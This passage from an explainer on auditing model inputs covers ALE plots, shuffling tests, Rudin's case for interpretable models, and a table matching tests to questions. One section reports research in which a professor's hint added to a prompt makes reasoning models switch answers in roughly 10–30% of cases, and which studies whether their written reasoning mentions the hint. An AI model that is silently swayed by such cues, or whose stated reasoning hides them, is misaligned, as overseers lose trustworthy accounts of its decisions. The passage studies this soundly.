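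An ALE curve shows only the average size and direction of the output's response to an input. If more years raise the score for half of the people in a bin and lower it equally for the other half, the curve is flat there. Wide bins bring back some extrapolation, and narrow ones contain too few applicants for a steady average. The method helps little with a yes-or-no postcode input, which can't be changed in small steps.

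Apley writes that ALE plots don't require extrapolation, but Borgonovo and colleagues list ALE among the methods affected by it. They differ partly in degree, since Borgonovo and colleagues agree that ALE keeps altered cases near the real ones. Borgonovo and colleagues also built two importance scores from ALE and tested them on Hooker and Mentch's ten-input formula. One gave values far from the correct conditional importance. The other gave the two correlated inputs the same importance as the three uncorrelated ones with equal weights, which correctly describes the formula's weights but not what each input adds to the others.

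Switching an input, tracing it over a wide range and shuffling it in the ordinary way can all create the same impossible cases as interventional SHAP. ALE and conditional shuffling reduce this extrapolation problem, and retraining avoids it.

### Adding a hint to a language model's prompt

A tester can check a language model, which has no fixed list of columns to shuffle, by adding an input and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then choose one of the other options at random, add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is correct, and ask again. They count a switch to the suggested option as an effect of the hint. The hint never names the model's original answer, so a model that already agreed with the hint can't be counted as relying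 on it.

The test needs a baseline because models sometimes change their answers for other reasons. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that chance and sensitivity to wording changed answers about 1–5% of the time, while hints led reasoning models to switch about 10–30% of the time. A tester could measure the baseline by adding a neutral sentence of similar length. The test's result applies only to the hint and questions used. Both papers have a different aim and use the switched answers to study whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

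### Use a model that people can read

In the lender example, we know the effect of postcode because we can read the formula. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.

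Rudin writes that an explanation can match a model's answers while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

Rudin's first argument is strongest against formulas that stand in for the whole model. It is weaker against a limited statement such as "this applicant's score falls by 0.2 if only the postcode changes", which is exactly true even though it leaves out a great deal. Rudin allows for this when she suggests calling many explanations "summaries of predictions".

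Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximate explanation can still be useful, as human experts' explanations of their own judgments often are. They cite a study in which radiologists who saw highlighted image regions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the AI system alone. They also cite evidence that explanations help people predict how a model will respond to changed inputs. But the lung study compared radiologists who had the highlighting with the AI alone, so we can't tell from that figure how much of the gain came from the highlighting. Hatherley and colleagues also base their case on benefits that would remain even if explanations couldn't reliably reveal spurious correlations. Those benefits may be enough for a clinic, but an auditor needs to find spurious correlations reliably.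 *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a middle position and calls for systematic validation of explanations, which for an audit would mean direct tests.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results led to larger improvements. She also reports that a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries. If each entry had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires would contain at least one.

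That evidence dates from 2018 or earlier. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reads her claim more cautiously, saying that opaque models may be more accurate on a wider range of tasks and that finding an equally accurate transparent one can take time, effort and expert knowledge. In a more recent comparison on the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues' regression explained about 92% of the variation in held-out prices, against 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. But this is a single dataset of 506 entries. The regression is also the model that predicted a price of −1,000, and with 13 inputs it can have up to 78 interaction terms, too many for most people to follow.

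A lender can train a readable model and a complex one on the same records, then compare their accuracy on new applicants. If the difference is small, the lender can use the readable model with little loss of accuracy, which makes it much easier to check whether postcode affects the score, and by how much.

### Which test answers which question?

| What the tester wants to know | Test | Main weakness |
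|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond to this input at all? | Change only that input in many cases | Finding no change doesn't prove independence |
| How many decisions does it alter? | Change it and count reversed decisions | The count depends on the cut-off |
| Does a small change matter for this person? | Repeated queries near the case | The number needed depends on an unknown steepness |
| How does the output vary over a numeric range? | Accumulated local effects | Opposite effects can cancel |
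| How much accuracy does this model lose if the input becomes uninformative? | Shuffling (model reliance) | Creates off-distribution inputs |
| Does the input add information that the others lack? | Conditional shuffling, or retraining without it | Correlated inputs can hide the model's use of it |
| Must every accurate model use it? | Model class reliance | Hard to compute, and depends on the chosen class |
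| Do outcomes differ between groups, perhaps through proxies? | Compare average scores or decisions by group | Doesn't show which input causes the difference |
| Does a language model follow a suggestion? | Add a hint and count switched answers | Applies only to the hints and questions tested |
| What is the exact rule? | Read the model | Requires a model simple enough to read |
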